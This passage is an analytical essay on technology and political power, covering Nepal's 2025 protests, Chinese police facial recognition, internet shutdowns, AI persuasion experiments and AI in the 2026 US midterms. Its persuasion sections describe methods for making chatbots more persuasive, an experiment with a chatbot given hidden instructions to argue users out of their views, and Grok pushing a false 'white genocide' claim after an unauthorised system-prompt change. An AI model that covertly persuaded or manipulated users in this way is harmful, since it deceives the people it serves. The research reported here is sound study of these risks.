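Nepal is a test of Tufekci's argument because its protesters tried to choose a leader online. On 4 September 2025 the government blocked 26 social media platforms that had not registered with it. Young Nepalis were already sharing videos that contrasted the luxurious lives of politicians' children with the poverty of most of the country. On 8 September thousands demonstrated in Kathmandu and other cities, and security forces killed 19 of them. The government lifted the ban that night. The next day crowds burned the parliament building and politicians' homes, and the prime minister, K. P. Sharma Oli, resigned. More than 70 people died in the unrest.

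The army took over security and asked the protesters whom they wanted as interim leader. The protesters discussed the choice on Discord, a chat service popular with video game players, where one group had more than 100,000 members. In an online poll they chose Sushila Karki, a former chief justice known for her rulings against corruption. She became interim prime minister on 12 September. The president dissolved parliament and called an election for March 2026.

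The movement had negotiated when it was only a few days old, which should be very difficult if Tufekci is right. But the poll gave Karki a weak mandate. Only several thousand people voted, in a country of about 30 million, and nobody could check whether they were Nepali or had voted more than once. The poll mattered because the president and the head of the army were willing to accept the result. If the army had kept shooting, or had preferred another candidate, the protesters could not have installed her through Discord.

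The Rastriya Swatantra Party, which a television presenter had founded in 2022, won a large majority in the March election. Its candidate, Balendra Shah, a rapper and former mayor of Kathmandu who was popular with the protesters, became prime minister. The protesters achieved much more than Tufekci's argument would lead one to expect. However, they mostly supported a party that already had candidates and local branches, rather than building an electoral organisation of their own in six months.

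The student-led protesters who drove out Bangladesh's prime minister, Sheikh Hasina, in August 2024 had no such party. Some of their leaders then founded one, but it won only a handful of seats in the election of February 2026. The Bangladesh Nationalist Party, founded in 1978, won a large majority and took power.

Youth protests in other countries left the government in place or ended with the army in power. In September 2025, a Moroccan group that organised on Discord demanded better hospitals and schools. The government promised more money for both and prosecuted more than 2,000 people, and the prime minister kept his job. In Madagascar, protests over water and power cuts began the same month. An army unit joined them in October, the president fled, and a colonel took power. The protesters soon complained that he had chosen a prime minister without consulting them. In Nepal and Madagascar,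 as in the Philippines in 2001, the armed forces largely decided whether a crowd could remove a ruler, and social media had little to do with that decision.

### Facial recognition in China

Police forces can also buy new technology after a protest to make the next one harder to organise. Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023), in *AI-tocracy*, studied this in China, where local police use facial recognition to identify people in camera footage. They combined news reports of 9,267 incidents of local unrest between 2014 and 2020 with a database of almost three million government contracts. Only about a quarter of the incidents were protests, and the rest were public demands and threats, such as threats of a boycott.

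Unrest led local police to buy more AI. The average prefecture, a unit of local government, signed 1.7 police contracts for AI per quarter. After unrest rose by one standard deviation, or about 18 incidents, it signed roughly 0.7 more in the next quarter. Purchases had risen only slightly before the unrest, which suggests that the police were reacting to it. The study also used weather as an instrument for unrest and found a larger effect. On a day when people are protesting elsewhere in China, a thunderstorm can affect whether unrest also breaks out locally, but it should have little other influence on what the police buy months later.

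It is harder to tell whether the technology worked, because police bought it in places where more unrest was likely to follow. Beraja and colleagues therefore looked at what happened when the weather favoured unrest. In prefectures where the police already had one standard deviation more AI, the increase in unrest during such weather was a quarter smaller (for example, six extra incidents instead of eight). Where the police had also bought more high-resolution cameras, the effect of the weather fell by at least half. Cameras without AI made no clear difference.

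Unlike the weather, the amount of AI a prefecture bought was not close to random, and prefectures that bought more may also have had better informants or more ambitious officials. Beraja and colleagues found that AI bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, did not reduce unrest, which makes it less likely that the results just reflect a modern, well-run local government. Adjusting for police hiring also changed the results little. But a police force that buys facial recognition may also adopt other methods, and contracts would not reveal all of them. Censorship could also bias the results if the same officials became better at keeping unrest out of the news, though the results were similar for protests, demands and threats, which censors probably treat differently.

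Even if the estimate is right, it applies mainly to small incidents. Bad weather may keep 50 unpaid builders from gathering outside an office, but it is unlikely to stop a national uprising. The researchers do not claim that China's political stability comes mainly from AI.

They also found that police contracts helped the companies that sold the technology. Within two years of its first police contract from an area with recent unrest, a company had developed about ten more software products than it otherwise would have, an increase of 49%. Some of these were for shops and other private customers, and the company became three times as likely to start exporting. The contracts brought money and probably valuable data. For example, one police department in Heilongjiang province ordered a system that would cover at least 30 million people.

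This creates a cycle in which unrest leads the police to buy AI, their money improves it, and better AI helps them prevent unrest. The cycle supports the social-shaping view of why technology changes, because the government's fear of protest influenced which kinds of AI Chinese companies developed. It favours the control view of who gains. The police also hired fewer officers after buying AI, so they may have needed less help from people who could refuse orders.

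### Do internet shutdowns work?

Governments with less advanced technology can cut people off from the internet. *KeepItOn Internet Shutdowns 2025* (2026), by the digital rights organisation Access Now, counted at least 313 deliberate shutdowns in 52 countries in 2025, the most the organisation had recorded. That was only 3% more than the 304 shutdowns in 2024, which took place in 55 countries, according to Media Rights Agenda's *AccessNow, #KeepItOn Coalition Releases Report on Devastating 2025 Internet shutdowns* (2026). The number of countries has grown much more over the past decade, from 28 in 2016, according to The Wire's *India, Asia-Pacific and the Surge of Internet Shutdowns in 2025* (2026).

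These totals are a poor measure of how often governments use shutdowns against protesters. Armed conflict was the most common trigger in 2025, for the third year in a row. The totals also count a cut in one district the same as a nationwide blackout. The Asia-Pacific region had 195 shutdowns in 11 countries. Access Now's *Resilience and resistance* (2026) counts only 30 in 15 African countries, but one of them covered all of Tanzania.

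That blackout began on 29 October 2025, the day of Tanzania's presidential election. The leader of the main opposition party was on trial for treason and could not stand. Protests broke out in several cities, and the government imposed a curfew and sent in the army. The internet stayed off for five days, during which officials declared that President Samia Suluhu Hassan had won about 98% of the vote. The UN human rights office later said that security forces had reportedly killed hundreds of people. Access Now reports that election observers publicly condemned a shutdown for the first time. Hassan stayed in power, but the soldiers and the curfew may have been enough to end the protests without the blackout.

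Iran cut off almost all internet access on 8 January 2026, as protests spread across the country, and security forces killed thousands of people over the following days. The streets became quieter, but here too nobody can separate the effect of the shutdown from that of the shooting. A shutdown may also help a government by hiding what its forces are doing. The political scientist Anita Gohdes found that Syrian government forces killed significantly more people during internet outages in the country's civil war.

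Studies suggest that shutdowns often fail to stop protests. Egypt cut off the internet and mobile phones on 28 January 2011. The political scientist Navid Hassanpour argued that this spread the protests from Cairo's central square to many other neighbourhoods, because people went outside to find out what was happening. But activists had already planned large protests for that Friday, so the crowds might have grown anyway. Jan Rydzak's 2019 study of India found that violent protests increased after shutdowns, while the effect on peaceful ones was unclear, perhaps because peaceful protests need more coordination than riots. Officials also tend to order shutdowns where they expect violence, so some of the increase may have happened without them.

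Nepal is a clearer case of a ban that backfired, since blocking social media gave people another reason to protest and those who could get round the block could still use Discord. A shutdown also stops businesses from taking payments and officials from sending messages. Manacorda and Tesei similarly say that African governments let mobile networks spread, despite the protests they caused, because the networks also brought economic gains. Mishra (2026) reports a warning by UNESCO, the UN's education and culture agency, that governments increasingly cut access during protests and elections. These governments evidently think shutdowns help them, though a frightened government may order one without knowing whether it will.

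### Has AI given autocracies a clear advantage?

*AI is neither the autocrat's silver bullet nor democracy's death sentence* (Carrozza, Bruni and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI has not enabled autocrats to stop protest. China has some of the world's most advanced surveillance, yet the China Dissent Monitor, which records protests there, has found that they are still increasing. In November 2022, people in several Chinese cities held up blank sheets of paper to protest against COVID-19 restrictions and censorship, and some called for the country's leaders to resign. The government dropped most of the restrictions within weeks, though the police used phone data to track down participants.

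Carrozza and colleagues give several reasons why surveillance has limits. It does not resolve grievances such as unpaid wages or land seized by officials. People can organise by word of mouth, and a post may spread widely before censors remove it. Heavy surveillance may also reduce trust in the government, which could make people more willing to protest.

A rise in protests does not prove that surveillance is failing, as the article acknowledges. Suppose a city had 1,000 protests last year, and an economic slump would raise the number to 1,600 this year. If facial recognition prevents a quarter of those, 1,200 still take place, a rise of 20% instead of 60%. The figures from *AI-tocracy* and the China Dissent Monitor can therefore both be right. Together they suggest that AI helps the Chinese government, but much less than the forecasts of total control imply.

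Carrozza and colleagues think the greatest danger is in countries that are still becoming autocratic. China spent decades building a network of neighbourhood committees and local police, but a government without one can now buy cameras and software as a package. If this is right, it counts against the amplification view, because weaker states would gain more than strong ones. However, the article includes no measurements to support the claim, and evidence from China gives some reason to doubt it. Police forces there that bought AI also hired a larger share of desk officers, presumably to deal with what it found. A government without such staff may be unable to act on most of what its cameras record.

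### AI and ballot initiatives

In some democracies, people can turn a demand into law without a protest. Switzerland and about half of the American states allow citizens' initiatives, in which people propose a law and put it to a popular vote if they collect enough signatures. The political scientist David Altman (2026) argues in *The AI Democracy Dilemma* that AI will make initiatives cheaper and more frequent. It can draft the legal text, find likely supporters and show volunteers where to look for signatures. Altman regards initiatives as potential "safety valves" because they give angry citizens a legal way to act.

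His detailed example is a fictional case set in a European country in 2029. A group with hidden funders uses AI to write an initiative for the mass deportation of undocumented migrants. It gathers the signatures in days instead of years, and fake online personas make the proposal look more popular than it is. The measure passes with 58% of the vote and causes a constitutional crisis. This resembles Tufekci's worry about protest, since collecting signatures slowly also forces a group to build an organisation and gives its opponents time to reply.

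How much AI would help small groups depends on which costs it reduces. Suppose a campaign needs 100,000 signatures to put an initiative on the ballot, pays collectors an average of $10 for each and spends $30,000 on lawyers. Free legal drafting would cut the $1,030,000 total by only about 3%. If AI also helped collectors find willing signers twice as fast, signature costs could fall from $1 million to $500,000. Some groups could then afford an initiative for the first time, but a wealthy interest group could pay for two instead of one.

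Altman proposes independent audits of algorithms, labels for AI-generated content and AI tools run in the public interest. A simpler safeguard would be a minimum period between the first signature and the vote, which would leave time for debate however fast the signatures came in. None of these measures would help citizens in countries like Tanzania, where the government decides who may stand for election and can turn off the internet on election day.

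## Propaganda: does AI make it more powerful?

Surveillance and internet shutdowns restrain people who already oppose a government, while successful propaganda reduces the number of opponents. Propaganda has to reach people and then change their minds, and a new technology may help with only one of these tasks. For example, a broadcast that reached 600,000 voters and changed one mind in a hundred would gain 6,000 supporters. A chatbot that changed ten minds in a hundred would gain only 2,000 if 20,000 voters discussed politics with it. German radio already had a large audience when the Nazis took it over in 1933. Most experiments on AI persuasion pay people to take part, so they don't test whether AI propaganda would reach an audience.

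### What makes a chatbot persuasive

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 UK adults and 19 AI models. Each participant rated, from 0 to 100, their agreement with a statement on one of 707 political issues, chatted with a model instructed to change their mind, and then rated the statement again. On average, participants moved 9.4 points more than people who had no such conversation. The figure measures movement on the scale, not the share of people won over, since someone who moves from 20 to 29 still disagrees.

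Talking to GPT-4.5 changed opinions 52% more than reading a 200-word message by the same model. A month after people talked to GPT-4o, 36% to 42% of the change in their opinions remained. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the research, describes experiments in three countries in which short conversations also shifted voters' preferences, and part of the shift lasted more than a month.

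The largest gains came from extra training and instructions. Hackenburg and Tappin's team trained a second model to predict which replies would change people's minds. At each turn, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one with the highest score. This raised the effect of a small, freely available model from about 6 points to 9, matching a 2024 version of the far larger GPT-4o. Telling models to supply facts and evidence produced a shift of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Telling them to appeal to the listener's moral values worked less well than the plain instruction.

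Computing power and personal data made less difference. Training a model with ten times as much computing power added about 1.6 points, less than half the 3.5-point gap between two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in their later training. Giving a model information about the person, such as their existing views, age or party, added only 0.4 points. This counts against the common fear that AI propaganda will work mainly by tailoring its message to each voter.

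The most persuasive models made the most factual claims, but their claims were less accurate. Overall, 81% of claims were accurate. When the researchers told a March 2025 version of GPT-4o to concentrate on facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions moved opinion by 15.9 points. It made about 22 claims per conversation, and 30% of them were inaccurate, so a participant read six or seven inaccurate claims, rather than the one or so in an average conversation.

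The inaccuracy seems to be a by-product of making so many claims. When the researchers told one model to invent information, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. A propagandist therefore does not need to tell a model to lie, but also has little reason to spend money on preventing false claims.

Telling a model to concentrate on facts does not always make it more persuasive. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, found that the same instruction reduced GPT-4.1's effect from 17 percentage points to 13. They also found that chatbots raised support for letting illegal immigrants pay the lower, in-state fees at state colleges by 20 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for a campaign video of 30 to 60 seconds. Because a conversation takes much longer than the video, the chatbots' advantage per person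 reached may not hold per minute of attention.

### AI against expert persuaders

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI with competitive debaters and professional persuaders in typed conversations. The 56 elite debaters included four world champions. They chose the issues, spent about eight paid hours on research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. AI was more persuasive than they were. Afterwards, 43 of them returned for coaching, in which they practised against the AI and saw what it would have written in their place.

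| Persuader | Average shift in opinion, in points out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI limited to human speed and length | about 9.7 |
| AI without limits | about 13 to 14 |

AI's advantage came from how much it could write. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited AI to a similar speed and length, its claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12, and it did no better than the coached debaters.

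This makes it doubtful that the result carries over to speech. The debaters typed about 34 words a minute, but people commonly talk at around 150, so a canvasser on a doorstep can make points several times faster than one at a keyboard. The canvasser on the doorstep can also see when a voter is losing interest.

Whether participants thought their partner had made things up had almost nothing to do with how many of the partner's claims were inaccurate. In a follow-up five to ten months later, AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had dropped from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. A party could still benefit from such conversations in the week before an election, but a government that wanted lasting loyalty would have to keep having them.

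### From opinions to actions

Political power depends on what people do as well as what they think. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) asked 14,779 UK adults to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and democratic reform. To sign, participants had to go to a separate website and enter a name and email address. A conversation with AI raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second.

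The chatbot versions that changed the most opinions did not gain the most signatures. In the second experiment, focusing on facts about the issue was among the best of eight strategies for changing opinions but the worst for getting people to sign, with a gain of 16.2 points, compared with 23.7 for a mixture of all the strategies. The researchers found no correlation between effects on opinion and effects on action, but they compared only 15 versions in one experiment and eight in the other, so they could have missed a moderate one.

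Opinions changed mainly among people who had not supported the petition, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who already supported it. AI seems to have helped with part of the collective action problem by getting sympathisers to sign when they would otherwise have left it to others.

This kind of persuasion favours whichever side has more passive supporters. Suppose 3,000 people in a town want a new road and 1,000 oppose it, and a fifth of each group signs a petition for its side, which gives 600 signatures for the road and 200 against. If both sides use AI to get two-fifths to sign, the totals become 1,200 and 400. The gap doubles from 400 to 800 without anyone changing their mind. An unpopular government would gain little from this, while an opposition with many silent sympathisers could gain a lot.

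But signing a petition is easy and safe, and the participants were being paid for their time. In the donation part of the study with canvassers, participants could give money from a £1 bonus to Save the Children. AI raised these gifts by 21 pence, three times as much as professional fundraisers did. We can't tell from either experiment whether a chatbot could persuade someone to join a protest where the police might arrest them.

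### Eight weeks with a secretly persuasive chatbot

Outside an experiment, people choose what to discuss with a chatbot. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested how much this matters. They built a chatbot service with web search, voice and image features, and recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota. Participants first spent four weeks getting used to the service. In August 2026, the researchers randomly assigned 3,160 of them to three groups.

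In the covert group, the chatbot had hidden instructions to argue against each person's view of universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone. A control group used the same chatbot without those instructions. The remaining participants also used the ordinary chatbot, then had one conversation at the end of the eight weeks with a chatbot that openly tried to change their minds about basic income.

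Velez and colleagues chose basic income as the subject to give covert persuasion a good chance of working. Few Americans have firm views on it, and it can come up naturally in conversations about jobs, money or the effects of AI. AI companies might also have a reason to promote it, as a response to unemployment that their products cause.

Eight weeks of covert argument by a chatbot moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, with a plausible range from zero to 0.069. A single open conversation moved it by 0.36, about ten times as much. The researchers estimate that in a vote on paying everyone $1,500 a month, the covert chatbot would have changed the result among its users by one percentage point in the intended direction, and the open one by 21 points. The covert estimate ranges from −1.6 to 3.7 points, so the true effect on votes could be zero.

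#### Why many people never met the argument

Basic income came up in only 3.4% of the covert group's conversations. Although the researchers paid participants to have at least ten conversations a week, it never came up for 40% of the group. Most people were asking about other things, and the chatbot could mention basic income only where it fitted naturally, and at most once in a conversation. Software also deleted closing paragraphs in which the mention seemed forced.

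After five weeks, only a third of the group had come across the argument. The researchers then added an economic story to everyone's daily news digest and suggested economic topics on the home page, which nearly doubled the share, to 60%. Other political subjects would have been even harder to introduce, because immigration came up in 0.3% of conversations on the service and abortion in 0.04%.

Limited reach explains only part of the result. The hidden instructions raised the share of people who received at least one persuasive message by 51 percentage points. The open conversation had an effect of 0.36, so if the covert messages had worked as well, the average effect would have been about 0.18 instead of 0.034. Dividing 0.034 by 0.51 gives an effect of about 0.07 on the people who received a message, the same calculation that turns radio's effect on a town into its effect on listeners. The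 covert conversations contained a median of 54 words about basic income, compared with 212 in the open one. People whose habits gave the chatbot more openings heard the argument more than twice as often as people who gave it few, but their views changed no more.

The timing of the survey also exaggerates the gap. Participants gave their opinions immediately after the open conversation, but some had last seen the covert argument weeks before. Among people who gave the chatbot an opportunity to make that argument in the final 24 hours, the covert effect was 0.099. That is still less than a third of 0.36, and these people may differ from the others, but it suggests that some of the effect had faded before the survey.

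#### What a determined company might still do

Velez and colleagues argue that a company would have to persuade more openly to have a large effect, and would then lose customers. Their evidence for the loss is modest. People in the covert group rated the chatbot as slightly more biased and were less willing to recommend it or keep using it, by about 0.13 points on a five-point scale, but they sent roughly as many messages as everyone else. A company with few competitors might accept losing some customers.

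The experiment also changed only the chatbot's instructions. A company could train its model to be persuasive, have it draw on biased sources, or slant its answers on many subjects at once, and it would have years to win its users' trust. On the other hand, the participants knew they were in a study and might see persuasive messages, and opinions on a well-known issue would probably be harder to shift than opinions on basic income. An outside auditor could ask a chatbot the same questions every week and look for changes, which would make a broad slant easier to detect than a few remarks about one policy.

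Even a small effect could decide a close vote. Suppose a million people vote in a referendum and 300,000 of them use the same chatbot. If one percent of those users switch sides, 3,000 votes move and the margin changes by 6,000. This estimate is probably too high for a real campaign, because the experiment's chatbot argued against everyone's existing view, while a company that wanted one outcome could convert only users who didn't already agree. But it could remind the others to vote. The experiment measured only opinions, so a larger effect on turnout is still possible.

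### Grok and control of a chatbot's instructions

Velez and colleagues designed their experiment with a real incident in mind. On 14 May 2025, Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, began raising the false claim of a "white genocide" in South Africa in answers to unrelated questions. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025) gives the example of a baseball podcast that had asked about a player's statistics. xAI blamed an "unauthorized modification" of the system prompt, the standing instructions a chatbot receives before each conversation. It said the change instructed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic.

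A newspaper owner who wants a new editorial line has to persuade or replace journalists, and some of them may object in public. A change to Grok's instructions altered its answers worldwide within hours, and may not have needed the owner's approval. Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) quotes xAI's statement that somebody had bypassed its process for reviewing such changes. An employee with the right access may therefore control a chatbot's slant. The Decoder (2025) reported that xAI had also blamed an unauthorised change for biased answers that February, and that it later published Grok's system prompts.

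The control is imprecise. In July 2025 Grok praised Hitler, and xAI removed another line from its instructions. Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics at George Washington University, said in NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) that language models do not "precisely understand their system prompts", so a small change can have unintended effects. The May change was also so crude that users noticed at once. A subtler instruction would have lasted longer, but the basic income experiment suggests that it would have persuaded few people. Publishing the system prompt helps outsiders check for such instructions, but it does not help them detect bias from training, such as bias learned from state propaganda in the training text.

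### AI in the 2026 midterm elections

American campaigns tried AI on a large scale in the November 2026 elections, mostly in advertisements. They spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads, more than 3,000 times as much as in the 2024 elections (Deck, 2026, *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*). Groups affiliated with the Republicans, who held the presidency, produced 90% of the ads.

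The Republicans nevertheless suffered heavy losses. James Talarico, a Democrat and one of the candidates most often imitated in opponents' deepfakes (realistic fake images, audio or video), won the Senate race in Texas. Javaid (2026), in *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere*, reports that Republican strategists think campaigns are still learning how to use the technology. The results make it unlikely that such ads can rescue an unpopular party, but they are weak evidence that the ads had no effect, since Talarico might have won by more without them. The ads were also one-way messages, which were less persuasive than conversation in the experiments.

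*43% of voters say they've been fooled by AI ads this campaign* (Rafferty, 2026) describes a Scripps News poll. The 43% had evidently discovered the deception by the time they answered, and others may have been fooled without knowing it. The poll does not show whether being fooled changed anyone's vote.

Better targeting may not help campaigns much. Javaid (2026), in *Postmortem of AI ads*, reports that data from this election will help aim future ads at very specific audiences. But using personal information added less than half a point to persuasion in the British experiments. Such information could be more useful for finding sympathisers who seldom vote.

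Few people sought political conversations with chatbots. *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026) cites a Pew survey in which 8% of American adults had used a chatbot for information about the election. In the chatbot records it describes, most political questions were factual, such as when to vote. Velez and colleagues cite figures from Anthropic for the last week of September, when about 0.5% of American conversations with its chatbot Claude concerned elections or voting, and about one in 10,000 asked for a voting recommendation.

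AI summaries in search results reach more people than chatbots do, because they appear without anyone starting a conversation. A survey by a foundation for political consultants found that about two in five voters had received election information from such a summary. *How AI muddies the waters ahead of U.S. midterm elections?* (2026), from China's state news agency Xinhua, relays this figure and gives examples of how campaigns have responded. Run for Something, a left-wing group, launched a service that tracks language models' answers about candidates and suggests ways to change them. A conservative organisation studied which sources the models cite most often. Both sides can compete to influence the models' answers, but the companies that run the models decide which sources those answers draw on.

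Campaigns that openly use chatbots to contact voters may also damage their own reputations. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, asked 1,800 people in the United States and 1,800 in the UK to imagine hearing from a campaign that disagreed with them on an issue they cared about. The contact came from a person in some versions and an AI chatbot in others. On seven-point scales, people rated the chatbot about 0.6 points less acceptable and judged the organisation behind it about half a point more harshly. They also felt it threatened their freedom slightly more, expected less good to come of it and were more inclined to avoid the campaign in future.

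They were just as willing to take part in the conversation, however, so their disapproval may not keep a campaign from reaching them. The participants were also judging a description, and might have reacted differently to a real chatbot. If the penalty is real, a campaign can avoid it by passing its chatbot off as a volunteer, as long as nobody finds out, which is a good argument for enforcing disclosure rules as well as passing them.

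### State-run AI propaganda

Governments that spread propaganda abroad have particular reason to hide its source, and AI makes this easier. In October 2026, OpenAI reported that it had stopped an Iranian operation that used ChatGPT to invent seven journalists and write their articles. The operatives placed almost 100 fabricated stories in small and medium-sized news outlets around the world, according to *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026). The researcher Darren Linvill said the articles seemed authentic enough for legitimate outlets to publish.

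This approach reaches the outlets' existing audience and gains some of their credibility. Readers who would distrust an Iranian state broadcaster may trust a local news site. But the number of stories doesn't show how many people read them, let alone whether anyone changed their mind. The operation also relied on a product made by OpenAI, an American company, which was able to detect it and shut it down. A government that runs a freely available model on its own computers doesn't face that risk, and in the British experiments even a small model of this kind could be highly persuasive after extra training.

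Chatbots are unlikely to be a reliable defence against propaganda. Ahmed and his colleagues at the Brennan Center, an American legal institute, tested popular ones between February and August 2026. The chatbots consistently rejected conspiracy theories about elections, but most could not identify AI-generated images, audio or video, even those they had made themselves.

### What elites might do with cheaper persuasion

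If AI does make opinion cheaper to change, rulers could use it for something less obvious than winning everybody over. In the mathematical model in *Polarization by Design* (Kunievsky, 2025), an elite can enact either of two policies only if at least half the public supports it. The elite may want the other policy next year because conditions change. The elite can pay to shift public opinion, but large shifts cost disproportionately more than small ones.

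Suppose the elite values enacting the policy it wants at 500, and shifting opinion by some number of percentage points costs the square of that number. This year the elite wants a tax cut, which 70% of people support. Next year it is equally likely to want a tax rise instead. If it does nothing now and does change its mind, it will have to move support for the cut from 70% to 50%, at a cost of 20², or 400. The expected cost is therefore 200.

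The elite can do better by immediately reducing support for the tax cut to 60%, which still lets the cut pass this year. This costs 10², or 100, with an even chance of another 100 next year, for an expected total of 150. The elite therefore gains by weakening support for a policy it currently wants, because reversing the majority costs less when the public is divided. Kunievsky calls this tendency the "polarization pull".

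Cheaper persuasion strengthens the pull because the elite can afford to change opinion on more issues. If 90% of people supported the tax cut, reversing that majority would cost 40², or 1,600. That is more than the 500 it was worth, so the elite would leave opinion alone. If AI cut the cost of persuasion to a quarter, the same reversal would cost 400, and broad support would no longer protect the policy.

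Competition can have the opposite effect. Suppose a rival will take power next year and always wants the opposite policy. With support for the tax cut at 70%, the rival would spend 400 to reverse it and gain 500. But if the present government raises support to 73%, which costs it only 9, a reversal would cost 23², or 529, and the rival would not attempt it. Kunievsky calls such positions "semi-lock" regions. A government that fears its successor may therefore prefer broad agreement to division.

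This protection disappears if persuasion becomes cheap enough. If it cost a tenth as much, even moving support from 100% to 50% would cost only 250. No majority would then be large enough to deter a rival, and in Kunievsky's simulations both elites keep the public close to an even split.

Kunievsky models elites' incentives but does not test whether elites act on them. The model defines polarisation as an even split of opinion, which need not involve hostility between the two halves. It also assumes that opinion stays where an elite moves it. If most of the effect of an AI conversation disappears within ten months, as Hackenburg and Wagner's team found, a government would have to keep paying to hold its 73%, and locking in a policy would be much less attractive.

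The most important assumption for political power is that the government has far more influence over opinion than the opposition. This is realistic where rulers control the media and, as in China, what chatbots may say. But in the United States, both parties could buy AI ads, and the side that bought nearly all of them lost.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues think persuasive AI could help small charities and activists compete with richer rivals but also give power to the companies that supply it, which can decide what their models argue for. The companies' advantage seems more secure. Activists can now train a persuasive model cheaply, but they still have to find people willing to talk to it, whereas the company behind a popular chatbot or search engine already has hundreds of millions of users. The company's influence will remain limited as long as those users seldom ask about politics.

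## Whether AI could free rulers from needing their people

Propaganda and surveillance help a ruler manage people whose work and obedience he still needs. Print, radio and the internet changed what those people knew and how they organised, but could not replace farm workers or guards. AI already does some office work, and with robots and drones it may do much of the work of soldiers and police. Some researchers therefore expect it to affect political power more than any earlier medium did, because a government that can replace people has less reason to please them.

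In an interview with Robert Wiblin, the computer scientist David Duvenaud called liberal democracy a historical "aberration" that arose because states needed educated, free citizens to compete in wealth and war. Moritz von Knebel (2026), in *Tearing at the Seams?*, also argues that modern democracy grew out of unusual conditions that may not last. Whether they are right depends partly on why rulers gave people power.

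### Why rulers share power

A ruler who needs workers, taxpayers and soldiers has to worry about strikes, tax evasion and mutiny as well as revolt. *Economic Origins of Dictatorship and Democracy* (Acemoglu and Robinson 2005) explains democracy mainly by the fear of revolt. In its theory, most citizens want democracy because it lets them vote for policies that favour them, and the elite opposes it for the same reason. When citizens threaten a revolution, the elite can use force, promise them better treatment or let them vote. It lets them vote if using force would harm the elite too much and the citizens do not believe its promises.

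Suppose a country's elite has a yearly income of 60. Sharing power would cost it 15, because an elected parliament would tax that income at 25%. Repression would cost 20: 12 for soldiers and police, and 8 in lost output, since people in prison or on strike produce nothing. If the elite did neither, it would face an even chance of a revolution that took all 60, an expected loss of 30. Sharing power is cheapest, so the elite concedes.

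Now suppose machines take over three-quarters of the work, including police work. Security costs fall from 12 to 3, and the output lost to strikes and arrests falls from 8 to 2. Repression now costs 5, compared with 15 for sharing power, so the elite represses, even though its members are no crueller than before. If the machines also raised the elite's income to 240, the same 25% tax would raise the cost of sharing power from 15 to 60.

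The elite might still be generous. Giving away 4 a year would cost it less than repression, and if that kept everyone content, the elite would not need force. Citizens might live better than before, but they would depend on a gift that the elite could withdraw at any time.

*A Theory of Political Transitions*, an earlier article by Acemoglu and Robinson, explains why citizens should want the vote and not only gifts from the elite. Revolt is most likely when people have little to lose, as in a recession, when many have no job. Suppose recessions come one year in five. An elite that pays 15 only in those years pays an average of 3 a year, and everyone knows the payments will stop when the economy recovers. The vote lets citizens take 15 in the good years too.

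The theory also applies to existing democracies. A rich minority may consider a coup if seizing power would cost less than it expects to pay in taxes, so machines that made force cheaper would make a coup more attractive.

### The record of votes, armies and oil

Britain's Reform Act of 1832 raised the number of voters from about 490,000 to 810,000 after two years of riots. The prime minister, Earl Grey, said he wanted to prevent a revolution. Acemoglu and Robinson (2000), in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?*, argue that most nineteenth-century Western elites extended the vote to prevent revolution. The economists Toke Aidt and Raphaël Franck later found that places near the rural riots of 1830 and 1831 were more likely to elect supporters of reform, so the unrest seems to have influenced the people who could already vote.

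Fear of revolt does not explain every extension of the vote. In 1867 Benjamin Disraeli's Conservatives passed a wider reform than their Liberal rivals had proposed, partly to win an advantage over them. New Zealand gave women the vote in 1893, though nobody expected them to launch an armed revolt. The political scientists Stephan Haggard and Robert Kaufman studied transitions to democracy between 1980 and 2000 and found that conflict between rich and poor played an important part in only a little over half of them.

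Some governments also extended the vote when they needed soldiers. Sweden introduced general conscription in 1901, campaigners demanded "one man, one vote, one gun", and parliament gave nearly all men the vote in 1909. Britain gave nearly all men the vote in 1918, after a war in which many soldiers had been unable to vote. But Russia introduced conscription in 1874 and had no national parliament until after the revolution of 1905, and North Korea has a huge army of conscripts and no free elections. Conscription may strengthen citizens' demands for the vote, but a ruler can still refuse them.

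Technology has already reduced the need for soldiers once. The political scientists Massimiliano Onorato, Kenneth Scheve and David Stasavage largely attribute the rise of mass armies to railways, which could move and supply large numbers of troops, and the decline of these armies to missiles and other weapons that strike from a distance. The United States ended conscription in 1973, and France and Germany later suspended it, yet none took the vote away from its former conscripts. This counts against a simple version of the theory, although all three governments still needed citizens as workers and taxpayers.

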